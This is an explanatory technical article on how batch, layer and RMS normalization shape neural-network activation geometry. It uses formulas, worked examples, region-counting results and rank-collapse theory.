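# How BatchNorm, LayerNorm and RMSNorm shape activation geometry

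## What the three normalizations compute

A normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through a neural network to a standard size or spread. The three kinds covered here are batch normalization (BatchNorm), layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm). Engineers use them to make training faster and more stable. They also restrict the lengths, directions and angles of the internal state vectors that one part of a network can pass to the next.

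A network processes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The numbers computed inside the network for one input are called activations. A layer's $d$ activations form a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with a length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$, and a direction, $x/\|x\|$. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) have the same direction, but the second is ten times as long.

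Training runs examples through the network in batches. The activation vectors for a batch form the rows of a table with $n$ rows, one per example, and $d$ columns, one per feature; $x_{ij}$ is the entry for example $i$ and feature $j$. BatchNorm computes its statistics over each column, while LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute theirs over each row.

### The formulas and where they came from

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced BatchNorm at Google. For each feature $j$ it computes

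$$\mu_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij},\qquad v_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sqrt{v_j+\varepsilon}}+\beta_j .$$

Subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation leaves a column with mean 0 and variance 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all entries of a column are equal. The gain $\gamma_j$ and the shift $\beta_j$ are learned, one pair per feature. Ioffe and Szegedy included them so that the network could learn to undo the standardization. Setting $\gamma_j=\sqrt{v_j}$ and $\beta_j=\mu_j$ recovers the original column, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. They also considered whitening, which removes the correlations between features as well, but they judged that finding the full covariance matrix and its inverse square root would take too much computation.

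Ioffe and Szegedy designed BatchNorm to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the drift in a layer's inputs as the layers before it change during training. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews later explanations for why BatchNorm speeds up training, including smoother objectives and more stable gradients. In Ioffe and Szegedy's experiments, an image classifier of the Inception family needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy without BatchNorm and 13.3 million with it. With BatchNorm, five times the learning rate and several other changes to the training recipe, it needed 2.1 million.

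The column statistics come from the whole batch, so during training the output for one example depends on the other examples in its batch. (After training, stored averages replace the batch statistics, and BatchNorm becomes a fixed affine map.) This dependence is awkward when batches must be small. It is also awkward in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and would need separate statistics for every step. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, therefore transposed the method and took the mean and variance over the features of a single example:

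$$\mu_i=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_{ij},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d (x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_j .$$

LayerNorm performs the same computation in training and at inference, and it works on a batch of one. The 2016 formula has no $\varepsilon$, but current versions, such as the one in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), add it inside the square root, with $10^{-6}$ as an example value.

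LayerNorm computes its statistics per row but still learns its gain and shift per column. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that these learned parameters therefore cannot reverse the normalization. BatchNorm has $2d$ learned parameters with which to reverse its $2d$ statistics, but LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector, and no fixed set of gains and shifts can restore them all. Ioffe and Szegedy recognized the problem in 2015, when they chose not to follow earlier methods that used single-example statistics because doing so discards the absolute scale of the activations.

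Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, conjectured that LayerNorm owes its success to the division and that the subtraction of the mean is dispensable. RMSNorm keeps only the division:

$$y_{ij}=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d x_{ik}^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

The root mean square of a vector is its length divided by $\sqrt d$, so RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ before applying the gain. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates. The two operations are the same when that mean is already zero. A vector's normalization scale is the number it is divided by, which is the standard deviation in LayerNorm and the root mean square in RMSNorm.

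Zhang and Sennrich supported the conjecture with experiments. On two English–German translation test sets, a model with LayerNorm had BLEU scores (which measure overlap with reference translations) of 22.6 and 23.6, and the same model with RMSNorm had 22.4 and 23.7. A thousand training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. Across all their models, RMSNorm reduced running time by between 7% and 64%, so the reduction evidently depends on the architecture and the software. The factor $\sqrt d$ mattered. When they divided by the plain length instead, the translation model scored 20.7 on the first test set, compared with 21.7 without normalization. Their general formula still added a shift after the gain, but current language models typically keep only the gain.

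### A batch of two rows

In this example, the batch has rows (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), every gain is 1, every shift is 0, and we ignore $\varepsilon$.

For LayerNorm, the first row has mean 2, so its deviations are −1, 0 and 1. Their variance is 2/3 and their standard deviation is about 0.816, and dividing the deviations by it gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In the second row, the deviations and the standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the result is the same.

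RMSNorm divides each row by its root mean square. For the first row, that is √((1 + 4 + 9)/3) ≈ 2.16, which gives (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). The second row's root mean square is 21.6, so the result is again the same.

BatchNorm normalizes each column separately. The first column holds 1 and 10, with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 4.5, so its entries become −1 and 1. The other two columns have means 11 and 16.5 and standard deviations 9 and 13.5, and their entries also become −1 and 1.

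| Input row | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (10, 20, 30) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) | (1, 1, 1) |

The two inputs differ only in length. LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove that difference, and no later layer can recover it unless something else carries it forward. BatchNorm keeps the two examples distinct but gives every column the same mean and spread, which flattens the pattern within each row, including the rise from 1 to 3.

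Suppose a second copy of (1, 2, 3) joins the batch. BatchNorm now maps both copies to about (−0.71, −0.71, −0.71) and (10, 20, 30) to about (1.41, 1.41, 1.41), although the original rows have not changed. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same outputs as before.

### Changes that leave the output the same

The next table generalizes the example by listing how simple changes to the input affect the output, for positive multipliers and with $\varepsilon$ neglected.

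| Change to the input table | BatchNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the whole table by a number | same | same | same |
| Multiply one row by a number | changes | same | same |
| Multiply one column by a number | same | changes | changes |
| Add a number to every entry of one row | changes | same | changes |
| Add a number to every entry of one column | same | changes | changes |

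LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only in the fourth line. Adding 5 to each coordinate of (1, 2, 3) gives (6, 7, 8), which LayerNorm still maps to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). RMSNorm maps it to about (0.85, 0.99, 1.14), whose coordinates are much closer to equal. LayerNorm removes the component of its input along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), which RMSNorm keeps.

Ba and colleagues made a similar comparison for weights. In their setting the normalization comes directly after a weight matrix, so each column of the table holds the output of one neuron. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its column by the same number, and BatchNorm cancels the change. LayerNorm cancels only a rescaling of the entire matrix, or the addition of the same vector to every neuron's weights, since that adds a single number to all entries of a row. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that if the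 weights grow by a factor $a$, the output does not change and the gradient with respect to the weights shrinks by the same factor, which restrains further growth.

These invariances to the weights hold when the normalization comes after the weights but not, as Ba and colleagues note, when a network normalizes a layer's input instead. Most transformers normalize the input, so for the matrices immediately after a normalization, only the invariances to the input remain.

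Rescaling a vector leaves LayerNorm's output nearly unchanged only while the vector's standard deviation stays well above $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 0.001 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The row (1, 2, 3) has variance 2/3, so $\varepsilon$ has almost no effect and LayerNorm returns about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Dividing the row by 1,000 gives (0.001, 0.002, 0.003), whose variance is about $0.67\times10^{-6}$. This is less than $\varepsilon$, and LayerNorm returns about (−0.77, 0, 0.77).

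### Where the layers sit

BatchNorm is used mostly in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called a feature map or channel. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the normalization to treat all positions in a channel alike, so for a batch of $m$ images and a channel of $p\times q$ positions, they computed one mean and one variance over all $m\cdot p\cdot q$ values and gave the channel a single gain and a single shift. In the terms used above, every position of every image contributes a row, and the columns are channels. Their Inception runs used batches of 32 images, so for a channel of 28 × 28 positions, each mean is an average of 25,088 numbers.

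Ioffe and Szegedy placed BatchNorm between the weights and the nonlinearity, so that a layer computes $g(\mathrm{BN}(Wu))$, where $u$ is its input, $W$ its weights and $g$ the nonlinear function. They reasoned that the sums $Wu$ tend to have a more symmetric, bell-shaped distribution than the outputs of an earlier nonlinearity, so fixing their mean and variance determines more of the distribution. A bias added to $Wu$ would have no effect, because subtracting the column mean cancels it; the shift $\beta_j$ takes its place.

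Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use LayerNorm or RMSNorm. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. It has a long series of blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to the stream. Attention blocks move information between positions, while feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. The rows of the table are token positions. LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalize each row separately, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the other vectors in the table or on the length of the text.

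The original transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition, an arrangement known as post-norm. The usual arrangement today, pre-norm, normalizes only the copy that the block reads. With $f$ for the block's computation, the two updates are

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x+f(x)),\qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x+f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed post-norm and pre-norm transformers at the start of training in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. In post-norm models, the expected gradients near the output are large, which makes a high learning rate unstable. Training therefore has to start with a very low rate and raise it gradually, a practice called warm-up. A post-norm translation model trained with the Adam optimizer reached a BLEU score of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm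 models trained well without warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the stream between blocks, so after the last block it is the sum of the initial token vector and every update. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum for the Llama family of open models. A final normalization rescales the sum, and the unembedding matrix then turns it into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks and therefore 65 normalizations, one before each block and one after the last.

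Each of these 65 feeds directly into a weight matrix $W$, so the gain adds nothing to what the model can compute. Multiplying coordinate $j$ by $\gamma_j$ and then applying $W$ gives the same result as applying $W$ with its $j$-th column multiplied by $\gamma_j$. But the gain does affect training. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the gains from a 0.12-billion-parameter Llama-type model in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, the final loss rose by about 0.028, or about 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate.

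RMSNorm has largely replaced LayerNorm in language models. GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models used LayerNorm. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, while classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm.

Models vary more in where they place the normalization. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka) describes two departures from plain pre-norm. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, $x \leftarrow x+\mathrm{Norm}(f(x))$. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the block's input and its output. OLMo 2's developers reported steadier training, but in the same comparison they also added RMSNorm to the queries and keys (the vectors whose inner products determine how much one position attends to another),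 so the effect of placement alone is unclear. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examines 16 pre-trained language models, including pre-norm designs, post-norm designs, and designs that normalize on both sides of a block.

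## What BatchNorm fixes in a batch and leaves free in each example

BatchNorm normalizes the columns of the activation table, so it constrains how each feature varies across a batch. It constrains the vector of a single example, which is a row of the table, much less than LayerNorm or RMSNorm would.

### Each feature's column lies on a sphere

Before the gain and shift, and with $\varepsilon$ neglected, column $j$ of BatchNorm's output has the entries $\hat x_{ij}=(x_{ij}-\mu_j)/\sqrt{v_j}$. Two sums follow directly from the definitions of the mean and the variance:

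$$\sum_{i=1}^n \hat x_{ij}=0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \hat x_{ij}^2=\frac{1}{v_j}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2=\frac{n v_j}{v_j}=n .$$

Each column is a vector with $n$ coordinates, one per example. Its coordinates sum to zero, so it is perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Their squares sum to $n$, so its length is $\sqrt n$. Every column therefore lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt n$ in the $(n-1)$-dimensional space perpendicular to the all-ones vector.

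*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses one lemma for both BatchNorm and LayerNorm, because standardizing any list of numbers, whether a column or a row, puts it on a sphere of this kind. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the row version as two projections, one that removes the mean and one that rescales the result to length $\sqrt d$. In BatchNorm, the gain then changes the radius of column $j$'s sphere to $|\gamma_j|\sqrt n$, and the shift moves its center to the vector whose entries all equal $\beta_j$.

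The sphere's dimension grows with the batch size. With two examples, the sphere consists of two points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so BatchNorm preserves only which example had the larger value. With three examples, it is a circle. In the Inception channel mentioned earlier, a column has 25,088 entries, and the constraint removes only two degrees of freedom.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that two units with similar gains and shifts have similar functions, so that a network could do without one of them. They leave the idea for future work. It does not follow from the geometry, because the gain and shift determine the sphere but a column can lie anywhere on it. In a batch of four, for example, the columns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have mean 0 and length 2, yet they are perpendicular.

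### Single examples keep different lengths

Adding the squared entries of all $d$ columns gives $nd$. Dividing by the number of rows gives the mean squared length of the examples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\hat x_i\|^2=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^d\sum_{i=1}^n \hat x_{ij}^2=\frac{nd}{n}=d .$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give every row the squared length $d$ before the gain. BatchNorm only guarantees this value as an average over the batch.

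In the earlier batch with rows (1, 2, 3), (10, 20, 30) and (1, 2, 3), BatchNorm changes every entry to −0.71 in the first and third rows and to 1.41 in the second. The output rows have lengths of about 1.22, 2.45 and 1.22. The squared lengths are 1.5, 6 and 1.5, which average to 3, the number of features. LayerNorm would give each row a length of 1.73.

An example's length after BatchNorm measures its distance from the batch average, with each feature expressed in units of its own spread:

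$$\|\hat x_i\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{(x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}.$$

An example equal to the batch mean becomes the zero vector, however long it was before. In a batch of $n$ examples, a single entry can reach $\sqrt{n-1}$ when all the other examples have the same value for that feature. For instance, in a batch of one hundred copies of (1, 2, 3) and one (10, 20, 30), each copy has length 0.17 after normalization and the outlier has length 17.3.

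The gain and shift change the mean squared length to $\sum_j(\gamma_j^2+\beta_j^2)$, which is the same for every batch. The squared lengths of individual rows still vary around this mean. In a CNN, each row is one position in one image, so all the vectors of one image can be longer than those of another image in the same batch.

### Standardizing does not remove correlations

BatchNorm gives every feature variance 1 over the batch but leaves the correlations between features unchanged. If $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ over the batch and $v_j$ is the variance of feature $j$, the covariance after BatchNorm is $C_{jk}/\sqrt{v_jv_k}$, which is the original correlation coefficient.

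If two features have a correlation of 0.8, BatchNorm gives each a variance of 1, but the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). The cloud of examples is three times as long as it is wide. Whitening gives the cloud variance 1 in every direction by replacing each vector $x$ with $C^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $C$ is the full covariance matrix.

The three-row batch is an extreme case because its features have a correlation of exactly 1, so BatchNorm's three output rows all lie on one line through the origin. Whitening cannot fix this because the covariance matrix has no inverse. The inverse is missing whenever a batch has no more examples than features, since $n$ rows with their mean subtracted span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Ioffe and Szegedy gave this as a reason for standardizing each feature separately, along with the computation that whitening requires.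 They also cited earlier evidence that standardizing inputs speeds up training even when the inputs remain correlated.

Examples can therefore still crowd into a few directions after a single BatchNorm layer. Many such layers alternating with random weight matrices, however, push the examples' vectors towards right angles to one another, as the next section explains.

### Where ReLU units switch

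Most CNNs apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(u,0)$, after BatchNorm. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the inputs where $w\cdot u+b=0$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The unit is on for inputs on one side and off for those on the other.

The hyperplanes of a layer's units divide its input space into regions. Within each region no unit switches, so the layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) explain how this extends to deep networks in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*. In the network's input space, a later layer's hyperplane bends wherever it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer, and the whole network is affine on each resulting region. The network's function can bend only at the boundaries, so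 their position determines where the function can follow the data closely.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, proved that BatchNorm moves the hyperplanes towards the batch. Their analysis sets every gain to 1 and every shift to 0. Unit $k$ then switches where $w_k\cdot u=\mu_k$. To see what is special about this threshold, keep the weights fixed and replace $\mu_k$ by an arbitrary number $t$. The mean squared distance from the layer's inputs $u_1,\dots,u_n$ to the hyperplane is

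$$L_k(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(w_k\cdot u_i-t)^2}{\|w_k\|^2}.$$

This is a quadratic function of $t$ whose only minimum is at $\mu_k$, the mean of the values $w_k\cdot u_i$. The units do not interact, so the batch means together minimize the total squared distance between the layer's hyperplanes and the batch. BatchNorm shifts each hyperplane to the position that minimizes this distance, without rotating it. Since $\mu_k$ also equals $w_k\cdot\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the batch's average input, or centroid, all of the layer's hyperplanes pass through the centroid.

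Without BatchNorm, a ReLU unit that takes only the first coordinate as input and has a bias of zero has its threshold at 0. All three examples in the three-row batch are on the positive side, so the ReLU changes nothing. With BatchNorm and a shift of zero, the threshold moves to the column's mean, 4, which separates the two copies of (1, 2, 3) from (10, 20, 30). More generally, any column that is not constant has both positive and negative entries after standardization, so with a shift of zero, every such unit is on for at least one example in the batch and off for at least one other.

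Dividing by the standard deviation leaves a layer's own hyperplanes in place but rescales the layer's outputs, which changes the angles at which the next layer's hyperplanes bend. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that hyperplanes close to the data affect this bending most.

They also took a residual network with random weights and counted the boundaries passing through small balls around 100 small photographs from the CIFAR training set and 100 images of random noise with the same mean and variance. BatchNorm concentrated the boundaries around the photographs but not around the noise.

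Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that this gives training a better starting point. They computed BatchNorm's statistics once for a randomly initialized network, froze them, and then trained the network without further normalization. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, a ResNet-50 initialized this way learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one that started from random weights alone. They attribute the gain to the position of the boundaries, but the frozen standard deviations also set the scale of the activations in every layer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

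The assumption of zero shift also matters, because fixing the shift at zero lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points in Balestriero and Baraniuk's ImageNet experiments. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 77.11% to 74.98%. Balestriero and Baraniuk call the effect negligible. They did not retune the training settings, and doing so might have recovered some of the loss.

### What the learned shift changes

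Qi and colleagues extended the analysis to learned gains and shifts, and to any activation function made of straight pieces. Such a function changes slope at one or more breakpoints; ReLU has a single breakpoint at 0. A unit with BatchNorm reaches a breakpoint $\tau$ when

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot u+b-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}+\beta=\tau .$$

The batch mean is $\mu=w\cdot\bar u+b$, so the bias cancels. Rearranging gives

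$$w\cdot(u-\bar u)=\delta\,\sqrt{v+\varepsilon},\qquad \delta=\frac{\tau-\beta}{\gamma}.$$

The hyperplane is offset from the batch centroid by $\delta$ times the spread of the batch along $w$. If the whole batch moves, the hyperplane moves with it, and if the batch spreads out along $w$, the offset grows in proportion.

For a ReLU unit with gain 1 and shift 0.5, $\delta$ is −0.5. The unit turns on above a threshold half a standard deviation below the batch mean, so if its values are normally distributed, it is on for about 69% of inputs. The ratio of shift to gain controls how often a unit is on, which is relevant to the selectivity of single units discussed later.

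To compare numbers of regions, Qi and colleagues consider a box around the centroid, containing every point whose coordinates all lie within $r$ of the centroid's. They then count the regions inside it. In two dimensions, when no three lines meet at a point and no two are parallel, the count is

$$N=1+f_1+f_2,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of lines that cut the box and $f_2$ is the number of pairs that cross inside it. Two lines that cross inside the box, for example, make $1+2+1=4$ regions. In higher dimensions the formula has further terms for three or more hyperplanes meeting inside the box.

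Let $s$ be the largest standard deviation of any input coordinate over the batch. Qi and colleagues prove that, neglecting $\varepsilon$, a BatchNorm hyperplane must cut the box if $|\delta|\,s<r$. They give a similar condition for several hyperplanes to meet inside the box, which requires small offsets and directions that are not too close to linearly dependent. The number of regions is at least one plus the number of cuts and intersections that these conditions guarantee. This bound does not depend on the biases or the batch's location.

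Without BatchNorm, the only bound that holds for all biases is 1, because suitable biases can move every hyperplane out of the box. A large enough shift can also move a BatchNorm hyperplane out of the box. The practical difference is that BatchNorm shifts normally start at zero, so every ReLU hyperplane initially passes through the centroid, and further movement is measured relative to the spread of the batch.

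Hyperplanes that all pass through one point make few regions, however. In two dimensions, 128 lines through a common point make 256 regions, while 128 lines in general position make 8,257. Small, unequal shifts can separate the crossings while keeping most of them near the centroid. BatchNorm's initial arrangement therefore gives the largest possible number of cuts but few regions, and the number of regions grows only once the shifts begin to differ.

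### Counting regions in trained networks

Qi and colleagues trained ReLU networks with and without BatchNorm on three synthetic two-dimensional datasets of 200 points each. After 100 passes through the data, they counted all the regions in a fixed box around the data's center. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Without BatchNorm | With BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
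| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 of width 128 | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of width 128 | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 1 of width 128 | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Two Moons | 3 of width 64 | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 1 of width 128 | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of width 32 | 2,617 | 38,255 |

Single-layer networks of widths 32, 64 and 128 had 71% to 85% of the largest possible number of regions with BatchNorm, and 24% to 55% without it. Extra cuts could explain at most 20% of the difference in any configuration, and the rest came from lines crossing inside the box.

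These networks had changed little since initialization. With 200 examples and batches of 64, one pass through the data takes four updates, and training took only about 400 updates in total. Qi and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001, which moves a parameter by roughly that amount per update, so by at most about 0.04 over the whole run. The shifts must have stayed near zero and the gains near 1. High counts would be expected from lines that started at the centroid and separated slightly, and they don't show what happens to the shifts over long training.

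For real images, Qi and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Counting regions exactly is infeasible in such high-dimensional spaces, so they measured the fraction of hyperplanes that cut a box of half-width $r$ around the centroid. In all three hidden layers and on all three datasets, this fraction was at least as high with BatchNorm as without it for every $r\ge0.01$. Below 0.01, the two fractions differed by at most 0.05, and only where fewer than 8% of the hyperplanes in either network cut the box. On two of the synthetic datasets, each layer had a box size at which almost all the hyperplanes cut the box with BatchNorm and almost none did without it.

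The first layer gives the cleanest comparison because both networks receive the same images there. In deeper layers, boxes of the same size may not be comparable because the two networks' activations have different scales. More cuts also do not guarantee more regions. Qi and colleagues counted regions on two-dimensional slices of the image networks and again found more with BatchNorm, but they did not directly measure how often three or more hyperplanes meet near the data. Their proof covers only the lower bound, and it remains a hypothesis that trained BatchNorm networks have more regions on average.

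It is also unclear to what extent having more regions near the data is desirable. Balestriero and colleagues describe a digit classifier trained without BatchNorm for about 37 times as long as it took to fit the data almost perfectly. In the slice they examined, the number of regions fell by half, and nearly all the remaining regions moved to the boundaries between classes. The function became smoother around the training images, which should make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the input. They suggest that BatchNorm works against this late change because it pulls region boundaries towards the data, and they leave open how to combine the benefits of both.

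### After training, BatchNorm becomes part of the weights

During training, the hyperplanes move slightly from batch to batch because the means and variances change. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that the variance of this movement is inversely proportional to the batch size, and they argue that a little movement helps by keeping class boundaries away from the training examples. When they added noise to raise the variance of the statistics by about 15%, the average accuracy of a small residual network over five runs rose from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR-100.

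The stored averages that replace the batch statistics at inference are running averages. After each training batch, standard implementations update

$$\bar\mu_j\leftarrow(1-m)\,\bar\mu_j+m\,\mu_j,\qquad \bar v_j\leftarrow(1-m)\,\bar v_j+m\,\frac{n}{n-1}\,v_j,$$

where $m$ is a small number such as 0.1. The factor $n/(n-1)$ corrects for the tendency of a small batch to underestimate the variance. After training, $\bar\mu_j$ and $\bar v_j$ stay fixed. For an input $z_j$ to the normalization, the output is

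$$y_j=\gamma_j\frac{z_j-\bar\mu_j}{\sqrt{\bar v_j+\varepsilon}}+\beta_j=a_jz_j+c_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\bar v_j+\varepsilon}},\quad c_j=\beta_j-a_j\bar\mu_j .$$

Both $a_j$ and $c_j$ are constants. If the preceding layer computes $z=Wu+b$, then with $A$ for the diagonal matrix of the $a_j$,

$$y=(AW)\,u+(Ab+c).$$

A layer with weights $AW$ and bias $Ab+c$ gives exactly the same output without normalization. In a CNN, all positions in a channel share constants, so folding BatchNorm into the preceding convolution multiplies each filter by one number and changes its bias.

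When BatchNorm comes directly before a linear layer, its constants fold into that layer in the same way: $W(Az+c)+b=(WA)z+(Wc+b)$. For a convolution with zero padding, folding forward needs a correction at the edges of the image, because the padding does not contain the constant $c$.

Suppose the running averages for a feature are a mean of 4 and a variance of 18, with gain 1 and shift 0. Then $a\approx0.236$ and $c\approx-0.943$, so an input of 10 always becomes 1.41 at inference. During training, a batch containing only tens would have become a column of zeros instead. The sphere constraint on columns therefore need not hold for new batches, though it holds approximately when a batch is large and resembles the training data.

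The folded weights still satisfy part of the constraint. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs $u$, and let $w$ be the incoming weights of one unit. The variance of $w\cdot u$ is $w^\top\Sigma w$. If the stored variance matches this and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the folded weights are $w'=\gamma w/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. Then $w'^\top\Sigma w'=\gamma^2$, so the folded weights lie on an ellipsoid, as Sun and colleagues point out. Rescaling the original weights by a positive factor leaves $w'$ unchanged, so comparing the sizes of raw filters in a trained CNN can be misleading, and an analysis should use the folded ones.

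Folding also makes additive analysis straightforward. The input to a ReLU is a sum of contributions from the channels of the previous layer, plus a constant. Removing one channel's contribution changes this sum by exactly that amount, since the stored variance does not respond to the removal. For a plain ReLU network of $L$ layers with folded weights $W_1,\dots,W_L$, the output for an input $x$ is

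$$f(x)=W_LQ_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots Q_1W_1\,x+\text{constant},$$

where each $Q_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The formula is exact throughout the region that contains $x$. It fails for changes large enough to switch a unit, and then the ReLU is responsible, because BatchNorm at inference adds no nonlinearity of its own. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new scale for every vector at inference too, so no fixed matrix can replace them.

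## How normalization changes the angles between examples as depth grows

A deep network can tell two inputs apart only if their vectors still differ in the last layers. Cosine similarity, a common measure of the angle between two vectors, is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. Over many layers, matrix multiplication, normalization and nonlinear functions can drive it towards 1 or 0. Most of the theory describes networks at initialization, with random weights, or simplified networks that lack some of the usual parts, and training can change the outcome.

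### Rank collapse

In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a random matrix. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others. If the largest stretch exceeds the second largest by 10% per layer on average, it is about 117 times as large after 50 layers. Almost any input then produces an output that points along the same line. Researchers call this rank collapse because the table of representations approaches a rank-one table, whose rows span only one dimension.

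Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) showed in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* that residual connections do not prevent rank collapse. In linear layers of the form $x+\gamma Wx$, with Gaussian weights and a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the representations still converged to rank one. One way to avoid the collapse is to make $\gamma$ smaller in deeper networks, for example in proportion to one over the depth.

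Rank collapse also affects the gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to one output unit's weights is the last hidden vector multiplied by a number. If all the hidden vectors lie on one line, so do these gradients, whatever the inputs were.

Daneshmand and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 units per layer and up to 32 layers on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). Without BatchNorm, the rank of the last hidden layer fell with depth, and networks with more than ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 passes through the data. With BatchNorm, the rank stayed high and accuracy fell only slightly at 32 layers.

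### A lower bound on the rank under BatchNorm

The theorem in the 2020 paper concerns linear networks with random weights and a version of BatchNorm that divides each feature by its root mean square over the batch without subtracting the mean. After this step, the $d$ feature columns have equal lengths. Let $\rho_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between columns $j$ and $k$. Then the quantity

$$r=\frac{d^2}{\sum_{j,k}\rho_{jk}^2}$$

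is never larger than the rank. It equals 1 if all the columns are parallel and $d$ if they are all perpendicular.

Weights drawn symmetrically around zero make $\rho_{jk}$ and $-\rho_{jk}$ equally likely in the long run, so two columns are no more likely to point in similar directions than in opposite ones. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that $r$, averaged over infinitely many layers, is at least a constant times $\sqrt d$. At width 256, for example, $r=16$ corresponds to an average squared cosine of about 0.06 between different columns. The same bound, up to a constant, applies to a stricter count that ignores directions with very little variation. The proof requires an input batch of full rank, a small $\gamma$ and some technical assumptions. In simulations with a million layers and widths from 8 to 256, the rank grew like $\sqrt d$ even without residual connections.

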